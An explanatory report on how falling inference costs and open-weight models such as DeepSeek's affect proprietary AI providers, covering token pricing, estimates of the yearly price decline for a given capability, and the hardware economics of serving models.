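# Falling inference costs, open-weight models and the competitive position of proprietary AI providers

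## What is being sold, and why open weights matter to its price

A large language model is a computer program that continues text, one small piece at a time, well enough to answer questions or write software. The American company OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and its rival Anthropic, which makes Claude, spend heavily to build these models and sell access to them without releasing the models themselves. Other developers, including the Chinese company DeepSeek, publish their models, so anyone with suitable hardware can download one, run it and sell access to it. The price of using a model of any given ability has also been falling fast. Investors, customers and the companies themselves therefore want to know whether the firms that build the strongest models can keep charging enough to cover the cost.

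### Tokens and the price list

Providers charge by the token. DeepSeek's *Models & Pricing* page defines a token as the smallest unit of text that the model recognises, which may be a word, a number or a punctuation mark. Models split long or unusual words into several tokens. As a rule of thumb, a hundred tokens make about 75 English words.

Producing tokens requires two kinds of computing, training and inference. Training sets the model's parameters, or weights, the billions of numbers that determine what it will write. The developer pays for training before it has any customers, and the cost doesn't depend on how many people later use the model. Inference means running the trained model to produce output. Every request takes time on a chip, so the cost of inference grows with use. Customers whose software calls the model through an API (application programming interface, which lets one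 program use another) pay for inference by the token. The revenue left after the provider pays for inference has to cover training and everything else.

The API price usually has three parts, which are input (the text the customer sends), output (the text the model writes) and cached input (text the model has already processed in an earlier request). Cached input is cheaper because a model processes the whole input and stores intermediate results before it writes anything. If the next request opens with the same text, the provider can retrieve those results from memory and skip most of the work. OpenAI applies a separate rate to each category and adds up the results. For GPT-6.1 Sol, its model for everyday work in October 2026, the rates were $2 per million input tokens, $10 per million output tokens and, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.1 Sol*, $0.10 per million cached tokens, 95%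 below the ordinary input price.

That third rate, for cached input, used to matter little. It now matters a great deal because of agents, programs in which a model works through a task in many steps and calls tools such as a web browser. An agent typically sends the whole history of the job back to the model at each step, so the customer pays for the same text repeatedly. Woolf (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic cut their LLM prices by up to 80%*, puts the share of input that comes from the cache in agentic coding at around 90 to 100%, depending on the provider.

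Most consumers who pay for AI have a monthly subscription rather than paying by the token. API prices are the easiest to compare because rival sellers post them in the same unit.

### Open-weight models and the companies that host them

An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. The term implies less openness than "open source", because the developer may keep the training data and methods secret and may attach conditions to the licence. DeepSeek's V4 Flash is typical. DeepSeek released the weights on 24 April 2026 and began selling access through its own API the same day (DeepSeek, 2026). The model has the standard MIT licence, which permits almost any use, including commercial use (Willison, *DeepSeek V4*, 2026). The download is 160 gigabytes, which is too big for most laptops to hold in memory but modest for a server. The model has 284 billion parameters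 but uses only 13 billion of them for each token, a design called mixture of experts, which keeps the computation per token small.

A proprietary provider sells access to its models and keeps the weights to itself. Other companies can sell that access too, but only with the provider's permission. Amazon and Microsoft, for example, both sell OpenAI's models through their cloud services because OpenAI lets them.

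Companies do not need DeepSeek's permission to sell V4 Flash. Hosting companies run open-weight models on their own or rented chips and charge by the token, often in competition with the developer. On 8 October 2026, four weeks after the release of V4 Flash's successor, V4.1 Flash, ModelIndex's *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash API Pricing & Speed* (2026) listed 31 providers selling V4.1 Flash. These firms did not pay to train the model, so they have no training costs to recover. They are somewhat like makers of generic medicines, except that they can start selling as soon as the developer releases the weights.

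If the only companies selling good models are those that trained them, they all need to charge enough to cover training in the long run. Once a comparable open-weight model is free to download, some sellers need only cover the cost of running it.

### Price, cost and margin

Discussions of cheap AI often confuse price, serving cost and margin. The price is what the customer pays. The serving cost is what the provider spends on chips, electricity and data-centre space to answer the request. The margin is the difference between the two, and the inference margin is that difference as a share of revenue, before the provider pays for training, salaries or anything else.

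Suppose a provider charges 3 cents for a request that costs 1.2 cents to serve. It keeps 1.8 cents, an inference margin of 60%. If both price and cost halve, the margin is still 60%, but the provider keeps only 0.9 cents per request and must sell twice as many requests to pay for the same training run.

By the sellers' own account, price and cost often move together. When OpenAI halved the price of its Sol model in September 2026, it credited improvements to inference and caching (Franzen, 2026, *OpenAI releases GPT-6 Sol and Luna models*). DeepSeek (2026) wrote that V4.1 Flash could serve more users at a lower cost and that the company was passing the savings on. These explanations are plausible, but a company has an obvious reason to attribute a price cut to better engineering rather than to competition.

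Prices also move when cost can hardly have changed. Zieminski (2026), in *DeepSeek V4 pricing, verified*, found V4 Flash listed at $0.14 per million input tokens on DeepSeek's price page on 5 August 2026. Later that summer the same page listed it at $0.22, and at $0.44 in the busiest hours of the Chinese working day. The model does the same computation at any hour, so DeepSeek was charging more at peak times because capacity was scarce. OpenAI's price list had GPT-6.1 Sol at $1 to $12 per million input tokens, depending on the level of service. Some of that spread must reflect cost, since a provider that promises quick answers cannot use its chips as fully, but an outsider cannot tell from the list how much.

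### One request, priced several ways

OpenRouter's *State of AI, 2026* (2026) provides figures for pricing a realistic request. On OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers can use models from dozens of laboratories, the average agentic request in October 2026 carried 86,200 tokens, about as many as a short novel. Input made up 99% of the tokens in agentic use. If 90% of that input comes from the cache, the low end of Woolf's range, the request consists of 76,804 cached tokens, 8,534 fresh input tokens and 862 output tokens.

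At GPT-6.1 Sol's prices, the request costs about 3.3 cents: 0.77 cents for the cached input, 1.71 cents for the fresh input and 0.86 cents for the output. Without caching, it would cost 17.9 cents. At DeepSeek V4 Flash's prices in late April 2026 ($0.14 input, $0.28 output, $0.0028 cached), the same request with caching costs about 0.17 cents, roughly a twentieth of the cost on Sol.

| Model and price date | Cached input | Fresh input | Output | Total (cents) |
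|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol, October 2026 | 0.768 | 1.707 | 0.862 | 3.337 |
| GPT-6 Luna, October 2026 | 0.077 | 0.085 | 0.043 | 0.205 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash, late April 2026 | 0.022 | 0.119 | 0.024 | 0.165 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash, after the August rise, off-peak | 0.054 | 0.188 | 0.057 | 0.298 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, September 2026, off-peak | 0.023 | 0.128 | 0.052 | 0.203 |

Small per-request prices add up because agents make many requests. OpenRouter's agentic customers averaged 112 turns per conversation in October. If each turn were a request of this size, the conversation would cost about $3.74 on Sol and 18 cents on V4 Flash.

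The totals depend on details that headline prices leave out. OpenAI charges $2.50 per million tokens to store new text in the cache, so if the agent stores all its fresh input, the Sol bill rises to about 3.8 cents. DeepSeek's cached rate was ten times higher on launch day, which would have made the V4 Flash bill about 0.36 cents, but the company cut the rate within days (The Next Web, *DeepSeek cuts V4-Pro prices by 75%*, 2026). V4.1 Flash's rates double at peak hours (Franzen, *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash debuts*, 2026), which raises its bill from 0.20 to 0.41 cents. The Sol figure has been steadier. GPT-6.2 Sol replaced GPT-6.1 Sol on 17 November at the same input and output prices (Willison, *GPT‑6.2 Astra and GPT‑6.2 Sol*, 2026), and OpenAI's *Compare models* page still listed the cached rate at $0.10 in early December.

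These figures compare only prices. V4 Flash is a small model, and at its launch Willison compared it with other small models such as OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Nano. Sol belongs to a stronger class. *GPT-6.1 Sol replaces GPT-6 Sol* (2026), from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, put it one point below OpenAI's flagship, GPT-6 Astra, on a composite index of ability. The twentyfold gap does not apply to every proprietary model, since GPT-6 Luna, OpenAI's cheapest current model, costs almost exactly as much on this request as V4.1 Flash does off-peak. So a proprietary company can match an open-weight price, and whether Luna or Sol is the right comparison for a DeepSeek model depends on what each can do.

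Even for a single job, the cost depends on how many tokens a model uses as well as the price per token. GPT-6.2 Astra is a fifth cheaper per token than GPT-6 Astra. Yet when Willison asked both for the same drawing at their highest effort setting, which lets a model reason longest before it answers, GPT-6.2 Astra cost 88.71 cents and GPT-6 Astra cost 63.21 cents. One setting lower, GPT-6.2 Astra was cheaper by almost half. A single drawing is weak evidence about the two models in general, but it illustrates why careful comparisons use the cost of a finished task. On that measure, Artificial Analysis found that GPT-6.1 Sol cost $0.72 per task on its index and GPT-6 Astra cost $3.26, for nearly the same score.

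### From cheaper computation to weaker companies

The argument that open weights threaten proprietary providers has several steps. Serving a model gets cheaper, and open-weight models come close to proprietary ones in ability. Rival sellers, which have no training costs to recover, offer those models at little more than the cost of running them. Customers can then leave, or threaten to, so proprietary providers cut their prices to keep them. The surplus on each token shrinks, leaving proprietary providers less money to train the next model and keep the lead that justified their higher prices.

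Each link in the argument can be true or false independently of the others. Cheaper serving alone would not change sellers' relative positions if all their costs fell together, and a better chip helps OpenAI as much as it helps a hosting company. The threat comes from combining low costs with a free model that is good enough, and what counts as good enough depends on the job. DeepSeek's own paper on V4, which Willison quoted at the launch, put its larger model about 3 to 6 months behind the frontier (the strongest models of the day). A firm that sorts invoices may not notice that lag, but one that sends an agent into a large codebase overnight may think a stronger model is worth paying for.

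Having many sellers does not guarantee prices near cost either. Merge's *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash* lists nine vendors. Five of them, including DeepSeek, charged $0.30 per million input tokens at peak hours, while another charged $0.135 for the same weights. Either these firms' costs differ widely or some earn much more than others, and a few may be selling at a loss to win customers.

Proprietary prices could also be falling for reasons that have little to do with open weights. Woolf interpreted many of the 2026 price cuts as OpenAI and Anthropic responding to each other, though he doubted that this alone could explain a cut as deep as 80%. If the two companies would have fought a price war anyway, open-weight models have at most accelerated it.

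Whether lower prices weaken a provider depends on volume. A provider that keeps half as much per request is no worse off if customers send at least twice as many requests. Paid tokens on OpenRouter rose 52-fold between early January and late November 2026, although much of that growth went to open-weight models.

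## How fast the price of a given capability has fallen

The case against proprietary providers depends partly on how fast computation is getting cheaper. Published estimates of the price decline range from about 10% a year to 900-fold a year.

*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) collected 21,024 listed prices for 3,208 models from 86 providers. It first compared each model only with itself at a later date, as statistical agencies do with software, and found that prices fell by 0.10 log points a year, or about 10%, over 2025 and 2026. Proprietary providers seldom reprice a model after release, and *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2026) found only one instance in data from April 2024 to November 2025. Customers save money mainly by moving to a newer model that does the same work for less, and an index that never compares two different models misses that saving.

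### Fixing a score and following the cheapest model

To measure how fast the price of a given capability has fallen, researchers choose a benchmark, which is a fixed set of test questions, and a target score. They then find the cheapest model that reaches that score at each date and fit a trend to those prices.

*LLM inference prices have fallen rapidly but unequally across tasks* (2025), by the research group Epoch AI, tracks the price of reaching a given benchmark score. One of its series uses GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice exam in PhD-level physics, chemistry and biology. GPT-4, which scored 33%, cost $37.50 per million tokens in March 2023, assuming three input tokens for every output token. GPT-4 Turbo did at least as well for $15 that November, Mistral Large for $6 in February 2024, Claude 3 Haiku for $0.50 in March and Gemini 1.5 Flash for $0.13 in May. Microsoft's Phi 4 lowered the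 price to $0.12 in December 2024.

The trend is a straight line through the logarithm of the price:

log(price) = a − b × t

where t is time in years. The price then falls by a factor of e^b each year, and for this series Epoch AI's factor is 40. The real path was much less smooth. Nearly all of the drop came in the first 14 months, and taking only the first and last prices gives about 27-fold a year.

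Epoch AI repeated the exercise on six benchmarks, which also covered general knowledge, mathematics, coding and head-to-head votes by human judges, at several score levels on each. Prices fell between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, with a median of 50-fold. The top of that range is doubtful because it extrapolates from four models released over seven months. In Epoch AI's published data, the steepest series is the one for GPT-4o's level on GPQA Diamond, which runs from GPT-4o itself at $7.50 in May 2024 to Phi 4 at $0.12 in December. The price fell about 60-fold in that time, and extending that pace to a full year gives a figure near 900.

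Guido Appenzeller of the venture capital firm a16z published an older and better-known figure, tenfold a year, in November 2024. According to an early version of the MIT work that Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues posted on the forum LessWrong, it applied to models scoring above 43 on MMLU, a general-knowledge test. That is roughly the level of GPT-3. Epoch AI's prices for that level fell from $60 per million tokens in November 2021 to $0.07 in October 2024, a little over tenfold a year. So the a16z figure was about right for models at GPT-3's level, which few customers in 2026 still want.

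### Pricing the whole task

Epoch AI left reasoning models out of its 2025 estimate. These models write out long working before they answer, which a price per token does not capture. Jean-Stanislas Denain later wrote in Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) that the estimate was not ideal evidence for this reason. Denain added that it was probably also unusually vulnerable to contamination, where developers train models on the test questions or tune them to the test.

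Newer work measures the cost of completing a task. In *The plunging price of thought*, Roodman (2026) found that the cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks covering mathematics, science and games of skill has fallen by about 47% a quarter since 2023, or 13-fold a year. In their summary of the report, *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) put the rate of decline at four times that of DNA sequencing costs and 18 times that of lithium battery costs.

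Their worked example is more dramatic than the average. In January 2025 an OpenAI reasoning model could score 75% on GPQA Diamond for about 30 cents a question. Just under 18 months later GPT-5.6 Luna, also from OpenAI, matched it for about $0.0004, a fall that Tabarrok (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly*, puts at roughly 725-fold. That works out at about 80-fold a year, six times Roodman's average rate, so it is a poor guide to what a customer should expect. (Roodman and Bye call the first model o3 but date it to 31 January 2025, the day OpenAI released the smaller o3-mini, which is probably the one they mean.)

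Gundlach and three colleagues at MIT also priced whole benchmark runs. For each model they took the number of tokens Epoch AI had recorded when running a benchmark and multiplied it by the lowest price any provider charged, which they recovered from archived copies of Artificial Analysis's price pages. They did this for GPQA Diamond, for a mock version of the American mathematics competition AIME, and for SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs to fix. Then they estimated, for each benchmark separately,

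log(run price) = β₀ + β₁ × logit(score) + β₂ × t + error

The coefficient β₂ measures how the price of a run changes over time at a constant score, and the price falls by a factor of e^(−β₂) each year. The logit of a score Y, ln(Y / (1 − Y)), stretches the scale near 100%, where extra points are harder to gain, so going from 50% to 75% counts the same as going from 90% to about 96%.

The main specification excludes any model that an earlier model had already beaten on both score and price. A cost-conscious customer would not buy such a model. This left 53 of 135 price observations on GPQA Diamond.

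| Benchmark | Models included | Price fall per year | 90% interval | Observations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | Best value, all models | 5.3-fold | 2.4 to 11.5 | 53 |
| GPQA Diamond | Best value, open-weight only | 4.6-fold | 2.2 to 9.6 | 35 |
| GPQA Diamond | Every model | 3.8-fold | 2.1 to 6.8 | 135 |
| GPQA Diamond | Every open-weight model | 1.2-fold | 0.6 to 2.4 | 72 |
| Mock AIME | Best value, all models | 11.7-fold | 5.3 to 25.9 | 42 |
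| Mock AIME | Best value, open-weight only | 4.7-fold | 1.9 to 11.3 | 30 |
| Mock AIME | Every model | 7.0-fold | 3.7 to 13.2 | 109 |
| Mock AIME | Every open-weight model | 2.7-fold | 1.4 to 5.2 | 55 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Best value, all models | 4.7-fold | 0.7 to 32.2 | 13 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Every model | 1.6-fold | 0.4 to 6.9 | 21 |

Gundlach and colleagues' main estimate, based on the best-value rows, is that the price of a given capability falls 5- to 10-fold a year. The intervals are wide, and they acknowledge that the one for the coding benchmark includes the possibility that prices rose. This uncertainty matters because much of the money is now in coding agents.

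### Why the estimates disagree

Gundlach and colleagues give three reasons why their figure is so far below Epoch AI's 2025 range. They priced whole runs instead of tokens, their data start later, and they have nearly ten times as many models per benchmark.

The first reason is sound for reasoning models but can't explain most of the gap. When Epoch AI checked its own trends by pricing whole evaluations, the largest change in six cases was from a 400-fold to a 200-fold fall a year, which is still far above ten-fold. Epoch AI's data contradict the second reason. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that prices may have fallen unusually fast in the technology's first years, before their data begin, but Epoch AI's median rose from 50-fold to 200-fold a year when it discarded everything before January 2024. The third reason, the number of models, is the most likely explanation, since a trend based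 on a handful of releases within a few months can take almost any slope.

The rate of decline also varies with the level of capability. When Gundlach and colleagues sorted models into bands by GPQA Diamond score, the price fell 31-fold a year in the top band and 1.7-fold in the lowest. They suggest that developers of stronger models made more use of cost-saving techniques such as distillation and mixture of experts. Starting prices may also explain some of the difference. The first model to reach a new level is usually large and has no rival at that level, so its price has more room to fall than the prices of models in the lowest band, which already cost cents. The 31-fold figure is the relevant one for a company that sells the strongest model, because it measures how quickly the capability it charges most for becomes cheap elsewhere.

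Zhu's quality-adjusted index falls much more slowly, by 0.73 log points a year, so prices roughly halve annually. It covers the whole panel of listed models, and most customers don't look for the cheapest adequate model every month. When Zhu removed benchmarks suspected of contamination, the ranking of models barely changed (a correlation of 0.998), but the index changed by 0.49 log points a year, two thirds of its size. A benchmark can therefore rank models reliably and still give a badly wrong rate of price decline. The other estimates here also rely on benchmarks, and none comes with a comparable audit.

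| Estimate | Period | What it prices | Fall per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu, same model over time | 2025–2026 | Listed token prices | 1.1-fold |
| Zhu, adjusted for quality | 2025–2026 | Listed token prices | 2.1-fold |
| Gundlach and colleagues | April 2024 to November 2025 | Whole benchmark runs, best-value models | 5- to 10-fold |
| Roodman | 2023–2026 | Cheapest way to reach a score | 13-fold |
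| Epoch AI | 2021 to early 2025 | Tokens, cheapest model at a score | 9- to 900-fold, median 50 |

Customers who always switch to the cheapest model that can do the job have probably seen costs fall 5- to 13-fold a year, while those who stay with the same model have seen almost no decline.

### How much of the fall is competition

Gundlach and colleagues also tried to separate technical progress from shrinking margins. This matters for forecasting because margins can shrink only until the price reaches cost, while engineering can keep improving.

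Their method assumes that competing hosts price open-weight models close to the cost of running them, so they treat the open-weight price trend as a cost trend. On both GPQA Diamond and the mock AIME, the best-value open-weight models got about 4.6-fold cheaper a year. They attribute part of that to hardware, assuming that the cost of a given amount of chip performance falls 30% a year. Dividing 4.6 by the resulting factor of 1.43 leaves a little over 3, which they attribute to algorithms in a broad sense that includes better training data and model design. They attribute any faster fall in proprietary prices to competition. Dividing the all-model figures by the open-weight ones gives a competition factor of about 1.15 a year on science questions and 2.5 on mathematics.

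Those two numbers are far apart, and both are uncertain. On GPQA Diamond, the interval for all models (2.4 to 11.5) is nearly the same as the one for open-weight models (2.2 to 9.6), so competition could easily have had no effect there. The result also depends on which models the sample includes. With every open-weight model included, the hardware-adjusted factor on GPQA Diamond is 0.85, which would mean that algorithms got worse.

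The method could also confuse competition with algorithmic progress. It would count technical savings that only proprietary developers had found as competition, and cuts in hosting companies' margins as algorithmic progress. Open-weight prices can differ from costs, as vendors' prices for the same DeepSeek V4.1 Flash weights show by differing more than twofold. When a LessWrong reader raised a similar doubt about the early version, Gundlach and colleagues agreed that many providers set prices with fast responses in mind, and said they knew of no empirical data that would settle the question. That version's estimates of the open-weight trend ranged from 3- to 12-fold a year, depending on the method.

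Newer hardware figures also change the split. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, puts the gain in chip performance per dollar at 49% a year since 2023, which leaves an algorithmic factor of about 3.1. But performance per dollar barely changed until mid-2024, then roughly doubled as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips, and that doubling falls inside the MIT window. Raw performance may also understate how much new chips improve inference. Li found in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that capacity to serve agents grew 4.6-fold while computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. If a similar gap existed in 2024 and 2025 and came from the chips, the algorithmic factor would fall below 2.

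The better evidence for competition is that proprietary prices dropped abruptly among models scoring 40% to 60% on GPQA Diamond, while open-weight prices did not. Gundlach and colleagues take this as a hint of competitive pressure. An early version of their paper also noted a change in the price trend around May 2024 and suggested that cheap open-weight models had pushed down the price of later proprietary ones.

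*Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) sorts 62 milestone prices from 2020 to 2026 into tiers and estimates how long each tier's price takes to halve: 1.10 years for economy models, 1.55 for the middle tier and 3.59 for flagships. A Chow test, which checks whether two separate trend lines fit better than one, put the strongest break at 1 May 2024. Du interprets this as the point when competition replaced technology as the main force behind falling prices. That month, GPT-4o launched at $5 per million input tokens, compared with $30 for GPT-4, and DeepSeek-V2 launched at $0.14.

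The paper is a single-author preprint and its statistics are weak. The trend lines explain 19%, 31% and 3% of the variation in price. Du compiled the prices by hand and defines the tiers by price, with no control for quality. The tiers are also inconsistent, since the middle one is meant to run from $0.50 to $5 but its leading example starts with GPT-4 at $30. To date the break, Du tried every candidate date and kept the one with the highest test statistic, 5.74, but reported the p-value (0.005) for a date chosen in advance. The usual 5% critical value for this kind of search is about 5.9, so the break just misses significance. Du also assigns hardware −0.9% of the cost reduction, which is hard to reconcile with chips that improve by half each year.

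Prices did fall faster in 2024, as Epoch AI's series also show. But a price list doesn't show whether a price fell because the model became cheaper to run or because competitive pressure forced a cut. Epoch AI considered shrinking margins as an explanation and found no clear evidence for it. The 3-fold figure for algorithmic progress is a reasonable middle guess, but the competition figure is closer to a residual, the part of the decline that the other factors don't explain.

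### The newest models cost more to run

While any fixed level of ability gets cheaper, the best available level has been getting more expensive. Gundlach and colleagues tracked the cost of running the top-scoring model of the day on each of their three benchmarks, and it rose between 3- and 18-fold a year. Both trends can hold at once. For example, if tokens become ten times cheaper but the next improvement in score takes a hundred times as many tokens, the new record costs ten times as much as the old one.

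That range is based on only five to seven record-setting models per benchmark, so the rate is rough. Other evidence supports the direction. OpenAI spent about $3,000 per task when it ran o3 at a high setting on ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, and running some models on SWE-bench Verified costs thousands of dollars. Zhu found that the price per completed task stopped falling because reasoning models increased token use faster than token prices fell.

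Some of the progress on benchmarks comes from spending more. Gundlach and colleagues estimated how fast scores improved with and without holding the cost of the run constant. For the best-value models on GPQA Diamond, the yearly gain in logit terms was 1.30 without the control and 0.68 with it, so about half of the improvement was associated with higher spending. Controlling for cost made much less difference on mathematics and coding. It made no difference among the seven models that set GPQA Diamond records, but that sample is too small to show much.

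The philosopher Toby Ord has argued that this burden will last. His *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* examines the tasks that the evaluation group METR uses to measure how long a job AI agents can finish. Agents can finish longer and longer jobs, but the dollar cost of doing them "may be growing even faster", according to the summary in *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread*.

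A companion essay by Ord gives a reason to expect this to continue. Developers now improve models largely through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and is rewarded for success. Ord compared two charts in OpenAI's o1 announcement. Using 100 times more inference raised the score on a mathematics test from about 20% to about 80%, while 100 times more reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33% to about 66%. Matching the gain from inference would therefore take roughly 10,000 times more reinforcement learning. On this view, better models score higher mostly because they write more, which raises the cost of every request.

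Denain, replying in February 2026, agreed that hard new tasks are expensive per use at first but disagreed about how long they stay expensive. Ord's cost comparison included only models that were the strongest available when released, so it did not measure how much the cost of the same ability fell afterwards. Denain gives the example of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to reach roughly 27%. In December 2025, GPT-5.2 at a low effort setting needed about 5 million. GPT-5.2's tokens were more expensive, so the total cost fell about threefold in eight months, or a little over fivefold a year. Denain's overall estimate is "very roughly" 5- to 10-fold a year. At the tenfold rate, a job that costs $50,000 when an AI first manages it would cost $5,000 a year later and $500 the year after.

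Denain also doubted the 10,000 figure. OpenAI had removed the numbers from the charts' horizontal axes, there were few data points, and one much smaller-scale study of reinforcement learning found that a better algorithm more than doubled the return.

Ord and Denain disagree less than it first appears, because Ord is describing the newest capability and Denain the same capability a year or two later. Evidence since then favours Denain on how quickly costs fall. GPT-6.1 Sol came within a point of OpenAI's flagship on Artificial Analysis's index for less than a quarter of the cost per task. A proprietary provider therefore has to spend heavily on inference to offer something new, and has only a short time to charge for it.

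Tabarrok is more optimistic about these companies, concluding that open models are less of a threat than they seem because frontier models are also getting cheaper to run at any given level of capability. The GPT-5.6 Luna example fits this view, since OpenAI made both models being compared. But when Gundlach and colleagues plotted GPQA Diamond scores against cost as of November 2025, open-weight models made up much of the cheap and middle parts of the best-value line, while the models with the fewest errors were mostly proprietary.

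It is uncertain how much further the price will fall. Denain expects that a model below some number of parameters can't be a capable general agent, however it is trained, which would limit how far the price can fall. Heavily distilled models also seem to be more brittle, and they do disproportionately well on benchmarks, so the price of real work may have fallen less than the price of a given benchmark score.

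## What it costs to produce a token

A price can keep falling only if the cost behind it falls too. Most of that cost is chip time, so the basic formula is short:

cost per token = cost of a chip per hour ÷ tokens it produces per hour

The hourly cost is mostly the chip's purchase price spread over a few years. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Zhuang, Qiao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) puts it at about $0.78 for an Nvidia A800 that its user owns. Depreciation accounts for $0.64 of that, and electricity and maintenance for the rest. Cloud companies charged $2.82 to $5.64 an hour for comparable chips. The $0.78 estimate leaves out the server, the network and the staff, and it assumes that the chip is never idle. If the chip is busy only 70% of the time, each useful hour costs about 43% more.

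The number of tokens per hour varies far more. In February 2026, SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers the chip industry, measured DeepSeek's R1 model running on Nvidia's H100 chip. One result in its *Running DeepSeek R1 on H100* was 74.2 tokens per second per chip, or 267,120 an hour. At $1.17 an hour, SemiAnalysis's rate for the largest cloud companies, a million tokens cost $4.38. The same chip running the same model can produce many times more or fewer tokens, depending on how the operator runs it.

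### Reading the prompt and writing the answer

When a request arrives, the server first reads the prompt, a phase called prefill. It processes all the prompt's tokens in parallel, so the chip does a lot of arithmetic for every byte it fetches from memory, and the speed of that arithmetic limits how fast prefill runs. The server also stores intermediate numbers for each token, known as the key-value cache, which the model needs to relate later words to earlier ones. Cached input reuses these stored results.

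Then the server generates the answer, a phase called decode. It can produce only one token at a time, because each token depends on the one before. For every new token, the chip has to fetch the model's weights and the stored context from memory but does very little arithmetic with them, so memory speed limits how fast it can produce tokens.

Erdil (2025), in *Inference Economics of Language Models*, turned this into a model of serving costs. In the simplest case, one chip writes answers for b users at once, and

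time per token = the larger of (p × N ÷ B) and (2 × N × b ÷ C)

Here N is the number of parameters, p is the number of bytes per parameter, B is the number of bytes the chip can read from memory per second, and C is the number of arithmetic operations it can do per second. The left-hand term is the time to read the weights, and the right-hand term is the time to do the arithmetic, at two operations per parameter for each user's token. Only the arithmetic time grows with the number of users, because the chip reads the weights once for all of them. Serving several requests together like this is called batching.

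Llama 3 8B, a small open-weight model from Meta, has 8 billion parameters of two bytes each. An H100 chip can read 3.3 trillion bytes a second, so it needs 4.8 milliseconds to read the weights. The arithmetic for one user's token takes about 0.016 milliseconds. At $2 an hour, a chip serving a single user therefore produces tokens at $2.69 per million, and its arithmetic units are almost entirely idle. The two times become equal when about 300 users share each read of the weights, which brings the cost below one cent per million tokens. Adding more users after that makes everyone wait longer without lowering the cost per token.

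Real servers do worse, because this calculation uses the manufacturer's peak speeds and ignores the stored context and the traffic between chips. The pattern still holds in practice. Zhuang and colleagues ran 2,993 medical requests through a 32-billion-parameter model on two chips. With 8 requests at a time, the job took 1,387 seconds and cost $0.61. With 128 at a time, it took 378 seconds and cost $0.17, but each user's text arrived at 7 tokens per second instead of 31. Most of the saving came by 64 requests at a time, and going from 64 to 128 cut the cost by only a tenth while nearly halving each user's speed.

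The difference between reading and writing also explains why output costs more than input on most price lists. Erdil calculated that Llama 3 70B would cost $0.11 per million tokens if an H100 did arithmetic all the time, and about $0.70 when it writes answers at a speed customers want, so the chip uses about 17% of its capacity. It probably uses 50% or more while reading prompts, so input would cost about a third as much as output. OpenAI charges five times as much for output as for input on GPT-6.1 Sol, a slightly larger ratio.

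### Why fast answers cost more

A single H100 can generate at most about 200 tokens a second for one user with Llama 3 8B, because it has to read the model's weights for each token. Operators can go faster by splitting the model across several chips, so that each reads only part of the weights. The chips must then exchange partial results about four times per layer. Erdil models each exchange as taking at least 6.8 microseconds, so a model with 80 layers spends over 2 milliseconds per token on exchanges. Adding chips makes each exchange slower, so every model has a number of chips beyond which buying more makes it run slower.

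The exchanges also carry more data when more users share the chips. Fast serving therefore means small batches, and small batches spread the cost of reading the weights over fewer people. SemiAnalysis's measurements of R1 on the H100 illustrate the trade-off, for requests with about 8,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output:

| Speed for each user (tokens per second) | Tokens per second per chip | Cost per million tokens |
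|---|---|---|
| 30 | 116 | $2.81 |
| 50 | 74.2 | $4.38 |
| 75 | 49.5 | $6.57 |
| 100 | 25.7 | $12.64 |

On newer systems the curve covers a wider range. For one configuration in SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Articles*, raising the speed for each user tenfold, from about 25 to 260 tokens per second, cut output per chip by a factor of thirty, from about 5,900 to 200.

Erdil's model matches the shape of this curve but greatly underestimates its level. It predicts $1.10 per million output tokens for DeepSeek-V3, which has the same design as R1, at 116 tokens per second and $2 per chip-hour. SemiAnalysis measured more than ten times that cost, at a lower speed and a lower hourly rate. Some of the gap is expected, because Erdil assumed short prompts and well-tuned software and was estimating the limit of what the hardware allows. The gap also means that operators had a lot of room to improve.

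Customers pay more for faster tokens. To reproduce the prices and speeds that hosting companies offered in 2024, Erdil had to assume that a token's value rises with roughly the cube of its speed, so a customer would pay up to eight times as much for tokens that arrive twice as fast. This is an inference from one year's market data, but it helps explain why OpenAI can charge several prices for the same model.

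### One day at DeepSeek

DeepSeek has published unusually complete figures for a commercial service. DeepSeek's *Day 6*, a note that closed a week of releasing its internal code in early 2025, covers the 24 hours to noon on 28 February, Chinese time. On average, 226.75 servers ran the V3 and R1 models. Each held eight H800 chips, a version of the H100 for the Chinese market. At an assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour,

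226.75 × 8 × 24 × $2 = $87,072 a day

DeepSeek then worked out what it would have earned if it had billed every token at R1's prices:

| | Tokens (billions) | Price per million | Theoretical revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input from the cache | 342 | $0.14 | $47,880 |
| Fresh input | 266 | $0.55 | $146,300 |
| Output | 168 | $2.19 | $367,920 |
| Total | 776 | | $562,100 |

DeepSeek's own total is $562,027, and rounding in the token counts explains the difference.

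Dividing the day's cost by all 776 billion tokens gives 11 cents per million. The note also gives each server's speed, which was about 73,700 input tokens per second (including those from the cache) or 14,800 output tokens per second. At $16 per server-hour, that comes to 6 cents per million input tokens and 30 cents per million output tokens. At the day's volumes, these costs add up to $87,100, almost exactly the stated total. On average, about 95 servers were processing input and 131 were generating output. If cached tokens cost nothing to serve, fresh input cost about 14 cents per million. R1's list prices were therefore about four times the cost for fresh input and seven times the cost for output.

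DeepSeek's headline figure was a "cost profit margin" of 545%, which is profit divided by cost. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported it as a theoretical profit margin. The inference margin, which is profit as a share of revenue, would be 84.5%.

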